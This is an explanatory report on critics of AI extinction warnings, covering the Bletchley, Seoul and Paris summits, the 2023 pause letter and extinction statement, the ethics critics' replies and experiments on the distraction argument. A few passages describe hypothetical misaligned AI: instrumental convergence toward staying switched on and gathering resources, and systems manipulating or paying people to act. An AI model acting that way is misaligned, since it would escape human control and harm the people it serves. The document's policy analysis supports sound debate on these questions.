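# Critics of AI extinction warnings and the decline of the Bletchley safety agenda

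## What the Bletchley agenda was and who disputed it

The UK convened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November 2023 to agree next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The UK government (2023) announced on the opening day that 28 countries, including the United States and China, had agreed a joint declaration with the European Union. The Bletchley agenda, the programme that grew out of the summit, had four parts: a shared scientific report on frontier risks, government institutes that test models, safety frameworks that companies write for themselves, and international cooperation that includes China.

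A second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, continued the programme. At the third, in Paris in February 2025, the hosts prioritised investment and economic opportunity instead. Critics had by then spent more than a year attacking the safety agenda, often on incompatible grounds. Researchers who study discrimination and surveillance objected that talk of extinction drew attention away from damage AI was already doing. Some investors feared that such talk would bring regulation, which they considered the real danger. Defenders of freely downloadable models saw the agenda as a threat to openness, and several governments saw it as a threat to growth. These critics did not necessarily cause the agenda's decline. Whether they did depends largely on which part of the agenda, and which risk, each of them was addressing.

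### The risks in dispute

Existential risk is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or permanently and drastically limits humanity's future. Extinction risk covers only the first of these outcomes. Permanent AI rule over surviving humans would be an existential catastrophe but not an extinction. Both terms describe the severity of an outcome, while misuse and loss of control are ways AI could cause harm, not necessarily by killing everyone. A cyberattack that blacked out a whole region, for example, would be catastrophic misuse but far less severe than an existential catastrophe.

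The UK focused its summit on misuse and loss of control. The government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* described misuse as a bad actor getting help from new AI capabilities with, for example, a biological attack, a cyberattack or interference with critical systems. Loss of control covered risks from advanced systems that people would want to keep aligned with their values and intentions. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) trace the worry about loss of control to the expectation that more capable systems will act for longer without supervision, towards goals that may conflict with human flourishing.

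Häggström (2024), a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, sets out the full argument in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. The argument is that machines far better than people at the kinds of thinking that matter for seizing power are possible, and that developers could build one in the not-too-distant future. Unless they take great care over its goals, it may put those goals ahead of human welfare. This last step relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that a system will pursue any goal more effectively if it stays switched on and gathers resources, so very different goals lead to the same dangerous conduct. Häggström grants that the claim about goals is not literally proven and that the timing is uncertain.

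Misuse requires none of these steps, only that a model helps somebody make a weapon they could not have made before. So a critic who shows that machines will never pursue goals of their own has answered Häggström but has not addressed the risk of bioweapons. Blurring the two risks could also help the other side, since an advocate who struggled to defend the extinction claim that had made the headlines could switch to misuse, which is easier to believe.

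Critics also disputed the term "frontier". The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* excluded powerful but narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because they cannot perform a wide variety of tasks. By the same reasoning, a program that matches faces for the police is also excluded. An industry body that four AI companies launched in July 2023 defined the term to cover only models that exceed the most advanced existing ones, so nothing then on the market qualified, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called the term an undefinable moving target that kept existing models out of regulation. The companies' commitments at Seoul used "match or exceed", which answers part of his complaint, but the threshold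 still changes as models advance, and narrow systems are still excluded.

### The working parts

The first part of the plan was a "State of the Science" report. A British minister told Parliament that Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, would lead the report, which was meant to build a shared understanding of frontier AI's capabilities and risks. An interim version was ready for the Seoul summit, and the full International AI Safety Report was ready for the Paris summit.

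The same minister announced what the UK called the world's first AI Safety Institute, a public body to research AI safety and test models. The institute relied on developers to give it access voluntarily. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems for testing before release. According to a Politico report of late April 2024, cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, three of the four had yet to do so. Computer Weekly asked the responsible ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

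Those agreements, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 21 May 2024, are the most detailed part of the agenda. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), sixteen companies made them, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, France's Mistral AI, China's Zhipu.ai and two firms from the United Arab Emirates. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text. Each company agreed to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training. It also agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, explain how it chose them, and describe the safeguards that would keep risk below them and what it would do if those safeguards failed. In the extreme case, it promised "not to develop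 or deploy a model or system at all". Each company was to publish such a framework by the Paris summit.

The promise not to build leaves each company considerable discretion. The company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether the remaining risk falls below them. It may change its approach if it explains why in public, and it may withhold commercially sensitive details if disclosing them would be disproportionate to the public benefit. The commitments are voluntary and specify no penalty for breaking them. Bengio, welcoming them in the government's press release, added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. The signatories also differed on the purpose. In the same release, the head of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, praised the industry for shifting its focus since Bletchley towards misinformation,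 data security and bias, while Meta's Nick Clegg recommended open-source models.

Cooperation with China was real but limited. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) reports that Chinese representatives from government, universities and companies attended the Seoul summit in person. However, the leaders' declaration from that summit, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), lists ten countries and the European Union, but not China.

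Supporters saw the Bletchley agenda as an addition to other work on AI rather than a replacement for it, though most critics disagreed. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh describes Bletchley as a complement to existing work by the United Nations, the OECD and the G20 on wider social questions.

### The camps

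The table lists safety advocates first, then the four groups of critics, and describes each position in terms its holders could plausibly accept. Open-source advocates mostly defend "open-weight" release, which lets anyone download a model's trained parameters and run or alter the model.

| Camp | What it fears | What it wants from the state | Whom it distrusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety advocates | Catastrophic misuse of frontier AI, or loss of control over it, up to extinction | Testing, limits on dangerous models and international agreements; some want a halt | Companies racing one another, and governments that take them at their word |
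| Ethics critics | Bias, surveillance, labour exploitation and concentrated power, all happening now | Enforceable rules on systems in use, and a say for the people they affect | Big AI companies, and those who spread extinction warnings |
| Accelerationists | Stagnation, and the loss of AI's benefits to fear and overregulation | To keep out of the way | Regulators, safety advocates and ethics critics alike |
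| Open-source advocates | A few firms controlling AI behind closed doors | Freedom to publish and modify models | Closed-model firms, and rules those firms help to write |
| Sceptical governments | Falling behind economically or strategically | Investment, light rules and a free hand for themselves | Rival powers, and foreign attempts to regulate their industries |

The rows for safety advocates, ethics critics and accelerationists draw on *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025), which compares one manifesto-style text from each group. The safety text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to be able to halt the development of superintelligence worldwide. The accelerationist text is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by the investor Marc Andreessen, and the ethics text is the research philosophy of the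 Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

One text per camp is a narrow base. MIRI, which calls for a halt, is at the far end of the safety side, and the Bletchley agenda never came close to asking for one. Oldenburg and Papyshev also say that some ethics critics consider reform futile, which fits poorly with their own remark that this camp favours regulation and influenced the EU's AI Act. The table therefore records what the camp demands and omits the view that reform is futile.

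For open-source advocates, the main issue is whether a release can be undone. In the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023), the chairs of the Bletchley discussions acknowledged that open models help research and transparency, but noted that nobody can withdraw a model with dangerous capabilities after release. Open-source advocates weigh that risk against the danger of a few companies holding all the capable models.

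These groups overlap, and their alliances change with the question. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was both a defender of open models and, in Häggström's classification, an accelerationist. In a June 2023 public debate on whether AI poses an existential risk, he and Melanie Mitchell, whom Häggström counts as an AI ethicist, argued against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark. Häggström points out that any two of the ethics, safety and accelerationist camps can side against the third. Ethicists and safety advocates, for example, both want caution. Émile Torres, a philosopher who criticizes both safety advocates and accelerationists, argues that the two groups share intellectual roots and would ally as soon as they thought superintelligence could be made safe.

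### Two fields that grew up apart

The quarrel between the AI ethics and AI safety communities predates both the Bletchley summit and the public alarm of 2023. In a lecture in November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said that until a few months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant nearly the same thing. He had since learned, as Häggström retells it, that the two communities despised each other.

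AI ethics and AI safety have different origins. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), a paper co-written by Luke Thorburn of King's College London, traces AI ethics to research on algorithmic bias and fairness, critical theory and the social study of science. AI safety goes back to mid-twentieth-century problems of control, but by 2023 many of its members came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and from the "rationalist" community around it. The two groups also had different manners. Thorburn and his co-authors had heard of safety researchers going to ethics conferences and bluntly asking people why they dismissed the risk of rogue AI. Such directness may be normal among safety researchers, but the people at the ethics conferences took it as interrogation.

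For years the two fields could ignore each other. Häggström notes that as late as 2020, the median estimate in the most respected forecast put transformative AI about three decades away, so one field could deal with the present and the other with the future. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the division did harm even so. They would count any research that aims to reduce harm from AI as AI safety, and they find that researchers often treat bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal to the field or outside it. The Bletchley summit on "AI safety" inherited this division, and the label matters because it affects who is regarded as an expert and whom governments invite to speak.

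The best-known work from the ethics side is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a conference paper of March 2021. In it, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked how big a language model, a system that learns to predict words from other words, should be. They began with the environment, citing an estimate of 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide for one unusually heavy training procedure, against about five tonnes a year for the average person. They then argued that internet text over-represents the people who write most of it, so a model trained on it absorbs their prejudices, and that no one can check a collection too large to document. They recommended gathering only as much data as a team can document within its budget.

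The title comes from their account of such a model as a system that stitches together sequences of words according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning". On their account, readers supply the meaning out of habit, and nobody answers for what the text asserts. If that is right, a model has no intentions to turn against anyone, and it is easy to understand the ethics critics' impatience with warnings about loss of control. But Häggström's argument depends on what a system can do, and Bender and colleagues assessed GPT-3 and its contemporaries in 2021, so their findings cannot establish what later systems can do. They also warned about misuse, citing an experiment in which GPT-3 wrote in the voice of a conspiracy theorist, producing text that extremists could use to fill their recruitment boards. The fields were divided mainly over loss of control, as Thorburn's paper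 also concludes.

The ethics side also had a grievance over how companies had treated its researchers. Timnit Gebru left Google in December 2020, before *Stochastic Parrots* came out, and later founded DAIR. Bender's University of Washington page on the paper includes a headline from that month about "the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google". Thorburn and his co-authors observe that some of the companies that fired people for raising the ethics side's concerns later invested heavily in the safety side's research. The ethics side had also asked developers in 2021 to think twice about ever larger models, which probably added to the resentment. Among safety researchers, Häggström recalls, talk of slowing AI down was more or less taboo until about 2022, for fear of seeming Luddite.

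### What "weakened" could mean

Saying that critics weakened the Bletchley agenda means at least that the agenda declined and that critics were a cause. The decline can be checked in four places, and the results may differ.

Changes in wording are the easiest to check, by comparing one summit's declaration with the next, but a government can drop a phrase while keeping the policy. Time on the programme is a better sign of what the hosts cared about. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who went to the Paris summit as a member of the safety community and was dismayed by it, reports that sessions on company safety frameworks had moved to hotels around the city. The shift away from safety had already started at the earlier Seoul summit, where the leaders' session covered innovation and inclusivity alongside the Bletchley commitments.

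Commitments can lapse while declarations remain supportive. The delay in giving the UK institute access to new models came to light in April 2024, when the agenda was still in favour, and a company might be slow to keep a voluntary promise even without critics' influence. Signatures are also a poor guide to whether commitments are kept. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit.

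The UK's institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025, but a change of name is much weaker evidence of decline than a closure, which would be the strongest. Oldenburg and Papyshev still found catastrophic risk on the institute's list of work, along with misuse, bias and "societal resilience".

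## The 2023 open letters and the ethics critics' reply

The quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety went public in the spring of 2023, over two short documents. The first was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that works against extreme risks from technology. The letter called on every AI lab to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose one if the labs did not agree quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue.

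The signatories also asked for new regulators, tracking of the most capable systems and of large stocks of computing power, watermarks to tell real media from synthetic, audits, liability for harm, public money for technical safety research, and institutions to cope with the economic and political disruption they expected.

Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the letter with advice from Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profit groups, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures. Elon Musk was the most famous signatory, but the economist Daron Acemoglu also signed, as did Gary Marcus, an AI researcher well known for doubting the abilities of language models. Evidently, people could sign without believing that superintelligence was near. FLI conceded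 that some signatories disagreed with parts of the text, and that somebody had maliciously added false names after the letter leaked early.

The second document came from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a Californian non-profit, on 30 May. CAIS's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single 22-word sentence declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google to speak more freely about AI's dangers. CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out that no leader of Meta signed.

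The letter called for action, while the statement asked only that extinction risk be treated as a priority, which probably explains much of the difference in who signed. A lab head who signed the letter would have been calling for a halt to his own most important project, and Roose notes that it attracted few signatures from the leading labs. Signing the statement committed nobody to anything. CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, told Roose that he had avoided listing thirty interventions because doing so would dilute the message. This allowed people who disagreed about the exact risks and remedies to sign together. Bengio and Russell signed both documents. CAIS wanted above all to make the subject respectable. In its announcement of the same day, *Statement on AI Extinction*, it hoped to bring existential risk further into the "Overton window", the range of views that people can voice in public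 without being dismissed as extreme.

The extinction statement named a priority but no policy, which left room for suspicion about which policy would follow. Earlier in May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the US Senate for government intervention and had backed licences for makers of the largest models. A reader who distrusted OpenAI could take the statement as an advertisement for its product's power or as a bid to help write the rules. In the full headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), the Los Angeles Times asked whether the statement was a marketing ploy. Brauner and Chan (2023), who had both helped to draft the statement and collect signatures, replied in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that most signatories, themselves included, were academics who did not work for industry. Their reply defends the professors' motives well, but it does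 not address what the company heads stood to gain.

### The reply of 31 March

Some of the sharpest objections to the pause letter came from people FLI had cited in support of it. The letter opens with the claim that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks to humanity, "as shown by extensive research". The first work in the footnote, *Stochastic Parrots* by Bender and colleagues, describes language models as stitching words together without reference to meaning. Gebru complained on Twitter that FLI had cited the paper for the opposite of its claim.

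FLI's president, Max Tegmark, defended the citations in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Citing someone, he said, "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", and not the whole letter. This defence fails for *Stochastic Parrots*, because its authors dispute that very sentence. They had warned about systems that lack anything like human intelligence, and they considered talk of such intelligence part of the danger. The defence works a little better for Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, another researcher who objected to being cited. She believed that AI could worsen existential threats such as nuclear war, but she was writing about systems already in use.

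On 31 March, the DAIR Institute (2023) published a joint reply by Gebru, Bender and their co-authors Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Mitchell had overseen ethical AI research at Google and by then worked at Hugging Face, an AI firm. The four agreed with a number of FLI's recommendations, including watermarking, which they had proposed themselves in 2021. They agreed that unelected tech leaders should not decide how AI develops, but they did not want academics "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley" to decide it either. They wanted the people AI affects most to have a say, such as migrants facing automated border controls, workers traumatised by filtering the output of generative systems, and artists whose work companies had taken.

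They also charged that the letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms", and listed worker exploitation and data theft, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. This is too strong, because FLI asked in the letter whether machines should be allowed to fill information channels with propaganda, and called for watermarking, which is a remedy for synthetic media. But the letter does not mention exploited workers or stolen data.

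The reply mixes four arguments, about exaggeration, responsibility, ideology and distraction. Each rests on a different premise and supports a different policy, so a safety advocate could answer one without answering the others.

### Exaggeration

Gebru and her co-authors argue that warnings about "powerful digital minds" exaggerate what the technology can do. They say this hype does immediate harm, because people who believe that a sentient being is behind a chatbot's text will trust that text too readily. To counter this, they want companies to make it clear when media is synthetic, and to document and disclose their training data and model designs so that outsiders can judge the systems.

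Other academics made similar objections. Responding to Hinton's warnings in *No need to wait for the future*, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) urged readers to recognise when "sci-fi is dressed up as science". A group of machine-learning researchers called superintelligent AI an even more speculative idea than AI with general abilities in *Let's focus on AI's tangible risks*, published in The Conversation. The hype argument therefore extended beyond the ethics critics, and people who build these systems also found the warnings premature.

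FLI answered that current systems already matched people at a wide variety of tasks, that it knew of no natural barrier to further progress, and that many labs were openly aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as good as the best humans at almost any task. It acknowledged that it might be wrong. Bengio gave a fuller answer that June in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*. He agreed that AI still lacked fundamental pieces, but pointed to the billions of dollars being spent to find them. Because of ChatGPT and GPT-4, he had shortened his estimate of when superhuman AI might arrive from 20–100 years to 5–20 years. He added that a system could be dangerous without beating people at everything. Skill with language might be enough if the system could manipulate people or pay them to act.

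The two sides were partly discussing different systems, since the critics were describing ChatGPT and Bengio was forecasting its successors. The critics' objection is therefore stronger against the letter's claims about existing systems than against Bengio's forecast. But the forecast relied heavily on expert judgement, and his own estimate had just shifted by decades. That shift could be a reason to take fast progress seriously or to distrust anyone's predicted dates.

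FLI also addressed readers who still thought AGI was hype, telling them "That's OK" before turning to misuse. Researchers had shown in 2022 that a model meant to design medicines could design biochemical weapons. This is a good reason to regulate existing systems, which the critics already wanted, but a weaker reason to pause training of larger ones, since the drug-design model was dangerous even though it was nothing like GPT-4.

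### Responsibility

Gebru and her co-authors also objected that FLI's language "misattributes agency", because treating the machine as the threat draws attention away from the firm that built it, chose its training data and sold it. They insisted that accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders". They saw the race between labs as a series of decisions that companies made for profit and that the law could change. They wanted companies to be responsible for making their tools safe and to answer for what the tools produce.

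The disagreement here was smaller than the tone suggests. FLI had also asked for liability and had accused the labs of an "out-of-control race". The two sides differed in how they explained the race. FLI believed that the labs would like to pause but feared losing to competitors, so a joint commitment would free them to stop. The critics believed that the companies were racing because it was profitable, not because they were trapped. FLI therefore thought a government would be helping the labs by making them all stop together, while the critics thought it would have to stop them against their will.

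In a June 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, *Nature* argued that talk of all-powerful machines lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. It quoted Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, a New York research group, who said that industry leaders' letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". Brauner and Chan's point about the many academic signatories only partly answers this objection. A list of computer science professors may be independent of industry and still leave out people such as welfare claimants whom an algorithm has wrongly accused of fraud.

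### Longtermism

The most personal criticism was of FLI's ideology. Gebru and her co-authors described FLI as a longtermist organisation broadly aligned with a vision of enhanced posthumans who colonise space and create trillions of digital people. Longtermism is the view that protecting or improving the very long-term future is among the most important moral tasks, largely because so many people may live in it. They called it a "dangerous ideology" that ignores actual harm. They also pointed to a footnote in which FLI had listed eugenics among technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects, and replied that eugenics has done very real harm since the nineteenth century. They concluded that people with such priorities should not set the agenda. Gebru and Torres later extended the criticism to a family of ideologies they called TESCREAL.

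The remark about eugenics is fair, and the footnote was careless at best. But a warning's origin does not determine whether it is true, and this warning does not depend on longtermism. Brauner and Chan argued that AI might outmatch people within twenty years, a span that climate policy routinely considers. Most people alive today would still be alive then. Someone who gave no weight to digital people in distant galaxies would still have reason to care about the eight billion people living now. The ideological charge has more force when applied to priorities. A person who counts trillions of future lives will accept far greater sacrifices in the present to reduce a small risk of extinction than a person who counts only the living, so readers were entitled to know which view the people issuing the warning held.

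### Distraction

The distraction argument spread furthest. Critics said that attention to existential risk takes attention, money or regulation away from present harms, and that governments should deal with those harms first. Mitchell told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". Mittelstadt and Wachter wrote on the Oxford Internet Institute site that focusing on imagined long-term risks does a disservice to the people and the planet AI already affects. As one example, they said a medium-sized data centre uses 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling, and added that nobody could be sure of the environmental impact because the necessary data was not public.

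*Nature* compared the extinction story to a magician's sleight of hand. It argued that if governments come to see AI as an all-powerful machine, they will compete to control it, which brings in investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. Altman had asked the Senate for regulation, but the argument could still hold if a government that fears losing the race is reluctant to slow its own companies, even when their chief executives ask for regulation. Marc Andreessen, who opposed such regulation, attacked the same warnings that June for the opposite reason.

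Nearly all safety advocates answered that the world can address both kinds of risk. FLI said that the challenges were not mutually exclusive and that it had supported measures against present harms, including the EU's AI Act. CAIS said in its press release that it was crucial to deal with the harms people already feel. Price and Connelly (2023) wrote more bluntly in *Nature and the Machines* that the critics were making the absurd assumption that nobody can worry about two things at once. Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher who had signed the pause letter, and the historian Matthew Connelly, who then directed Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, circulated the paper, a reply to *Nature*, in July. The journal printed a letter from them, *AI governance must deal with long-term risks as well*, in October.

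Brauner and Chan gave a better version of this answer, arguing that present and future harms share causes, so work on one can help with the other. One cause is that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably do what their designers intend. They cited a healthcare algorithm that was supposed to allocate care by need but used past spending as a stand-in. Because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, the algorithm discriminated against them. The other cause is competition with little accountability, which pushes organisations to deploy systems before checking them. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a joint paper from safety advocates that October, also rejected an either/or choice. In 2019, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had already called the supposed gap between the two sets of issues a mistake in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*.

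An ethics critic could accept the health example and draw a different lesson from it, that people chose to measure need by spending and approved the result. In The Conversation's *Let's base AI debates on reality, not extreme fears about the future*, a critic of the pause letter objected to this habit of treating social harms as technical projects to be solved.

None of this settles the distraction argument. Price and Connelly show that a person can worry about two things, and Brauner and Chan show that one policy may help with both. But the critics' claim was about what newspapers and legislators with limited time would do, and neither side offered much evidence about that in 2023.

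### How low the bar should be

Price's second objection to *Nature* does not depend on whether attention is scarce. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2024), an expanded version of the reply, sets out a rule of risk management: the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms follow this rule when they test many healthy people with chest pain to avoid sending home the few who are having a heart attack. NASA broke it in 1986, when managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make the seals on the space shuttle *Challenger* fail. The shuttle exploded after launch, killing all seven crew members.

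Price suggested using commercial aviation to set a crude ceiling on acceptable risk for a threat to the whole species. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly one in ten million per flight. By this standard, anyone who wants to dismiss existential risk from AI would have to be confident that it is no higher than that, and Price doubted that *Nature*'s editors had the expertise to be so confident.

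Bengio's FAQ offers a way to see how demanding this is. He asks readers to give probabilities to four events. In A, people learn within ten years how to build superhuman AI at a price that a midsize company can afford. In B, given A, somebody deliberately sets such a system a catastrophic goal. In C, also given A, somebody's instructions make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. In D, existing defences protect us anyway. The approximate risk is then

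P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if they are independent. A reader who is very sceptical about superhuman AI might give A only 1%, B and C 50% each, and D 90%. These invented numbers give 0.01 × 0.75 × 0.1, or about one in 1,300, which is thousands of times higher than Price's ceiling. The comparison is loose, because Bengio counts severe damage to democracy and human rights as catastrophic, while Price's ceiling is for threats to the species. Still, it shows that ordinary scepticism is not enough to dismiss the risk on Price's terms.

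There are two obvious objections to Price's argument. The first is that it would let a large enough imagined disaster justify prohibiting almost anything, a problem known as Pascal's mugging. Price agrees that this would be a problem for tiny probabilities, but replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are much larger. The second is that such numbers are meaningless. Price answers that nobody had large statistical trials for *Challenger* either, and that decision-makers often have to rely on rough expert judgement. His analogy is weaker here, as he partly concedes, because the *Challenger* engineers had designed the system they were worried about, while nobody has built the AI that Bengio fears and there are major figures in the field on both sides.

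Price also moves too quickly past the arms-race argument. He treats it as an attack on scientists' motives, but it is mainly a claim about effects. If loud warnings make governments race, a false alarm does harm, and even a true one could make things worse. Even if the bar for studying a risk is low, the bar for putting it at the top of the world's agenda may be higher. Price does establish that *Nature* had no good grounds for calling the concern "fearmongering", but this doesn't settle whether the journal was right about priorities.

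### What the critics wanted regulated

The ethics critics still wanted AI companies to be regulated. Gebru and her co-authors wrote that regulation must shape what corporations do. *Nature*'s editors wanted companies to hand their data in full to independent regulators, as drug firms do with clinical trials, and welcomed the progress of the EU's AI Act. The table compares the pause letter with the reply of 31 March.

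| Measure | Pause letter | Reply of 31 March |
|---|---|---|
| Marking synthetic media | Yes | Yes |
| Making developers answer for harm | Yes | Yes |
| Disclosing training data and model design | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Protecting workers from exploitation | Not mentioned | Yes |
| A say for the people AI affects most | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Independent audits | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Tracking computing power | Yes | Not mentioned |
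| Public money for technical safety research | Yes | Not mentioned |
| A six-month pause on the largest models | Yes | Not endorsed |

The critics' demands would mostly bind companies that already had products on the market, while FLI's most distinctive demands were about models that did not yet exist and were harder to define. Mitchell complained to Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. FLI suggested using a training run's computation as a proxy and pausing runs above some threshold, but it did not specify the threshold.

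Brauner and Chan tried to write a programme for both camps. They proposed public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits backed by enforceable standards, human control over critical decisions, and moving money from making AI smarter to making it safer and studying its social effects. An ethics critic could have supported most of this, though none of these measures alone would have stopped a lab from training its next model.

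## Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The distraction argument that critics made in 2023 combines three claims. Warnings about extinction might make the public care less about bias or job losses, they might draw grants and researchers away from those problems, or they might take up the limited time of ministers, officials and legislators. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one could be true even if the others are false.

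### What the public worries about

The distraction claim is easiest to test on the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the UK. In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read five about its present dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be consistent across groups.

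Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February 2024, 3,000 Americans rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this question mixed up how likely a harm was with how much it would matter, so in May they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons two separate questions, how likely each outcome was within ten years and what impact it would have if it happened. In June they asked 4,800 more Americans all three questions.

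The June participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. The table shows how reading the existential headlines changed the ratings. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, some results will look significant by chance, so they corrected the P values in the last column for this. A value below 0.05 is usually considered significant.

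| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate risks | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
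| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people somewhat more afraid of existential risk. Ratings for immediate risks also rose in six of the seven estimates, though only one of those increases is clearly more than chance. The ratings should have fallen if fear of existential risk made people worry less about other things.

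The exception is the May result for impact, which only just missed the threshold. It is what we would expect if the distraction argument were right and biased algorithms seemed to matter less next to extinction. The June experiment did not reproduce it, and deserves more weight because it had more participants and each rated every statement in a category instead of one picked at random. However, half of the May participants were British and none of the June participants were, so there could still be an effect confined to Britain.

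The design has other limits. Participants read five headlines once and answered questions immediately, which is very different from following months of news coverage. By 2024 the control group had also lived through a year of extinction warnings, so the experiments measured the effect of further exposure. Participants also didn't have to choose between the two kinds of risk, since they could rate both eight out of ten. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants about AI policy and about signing a petition, which would come closer to measuring political priorities, but their article concentrates on capability, likelihood and impact.

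In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes described the finding more carefully than the paper's title does. She said that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". Some readers on the safety side went much further. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, said that Hoes had checked the distraction claim and that it "simply is not true". The experiments support Hoes's wording but not the post's, because they tested only what individuals worry about.

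*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) describes existential-risk talk as an ideological distraction from surveillance capitalism, the business of profiting from data about people's behaviour. It argues that the public comes to accept present harms as the "inevitable price" of averting an apocalypse. Asking people how serious those harms are would not test this claim, because someone could rate job losses as seriously as ever and still accept them for that reason. Researchers would have to ask what people were willing to put up with.

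### Money and researchers

If the warnings had diverted money from work on present harms, the organisations doing that work should have struggled after the spring of 2023. Grunewald looked for signs of this that year and mostly found none. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) uses that analysis as its main empirical evidence against the distraction argument. Grunewald works in AI governance and declared a leaning towards the safety side.

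Two groups that work on AI's present harms received larger grants in August 2023, after both open letters. In 2021 the Ford Foundation had given $570,000 over five years to the Algorithmic Justice League, an American group that campaigns against biased algorithms. Its new grant was $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, had received $1 million over three years in 2021, and its new grant was $1.1 million over two years. On 1 November, the day the Bletchley summit opened, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, though they set no timetable.

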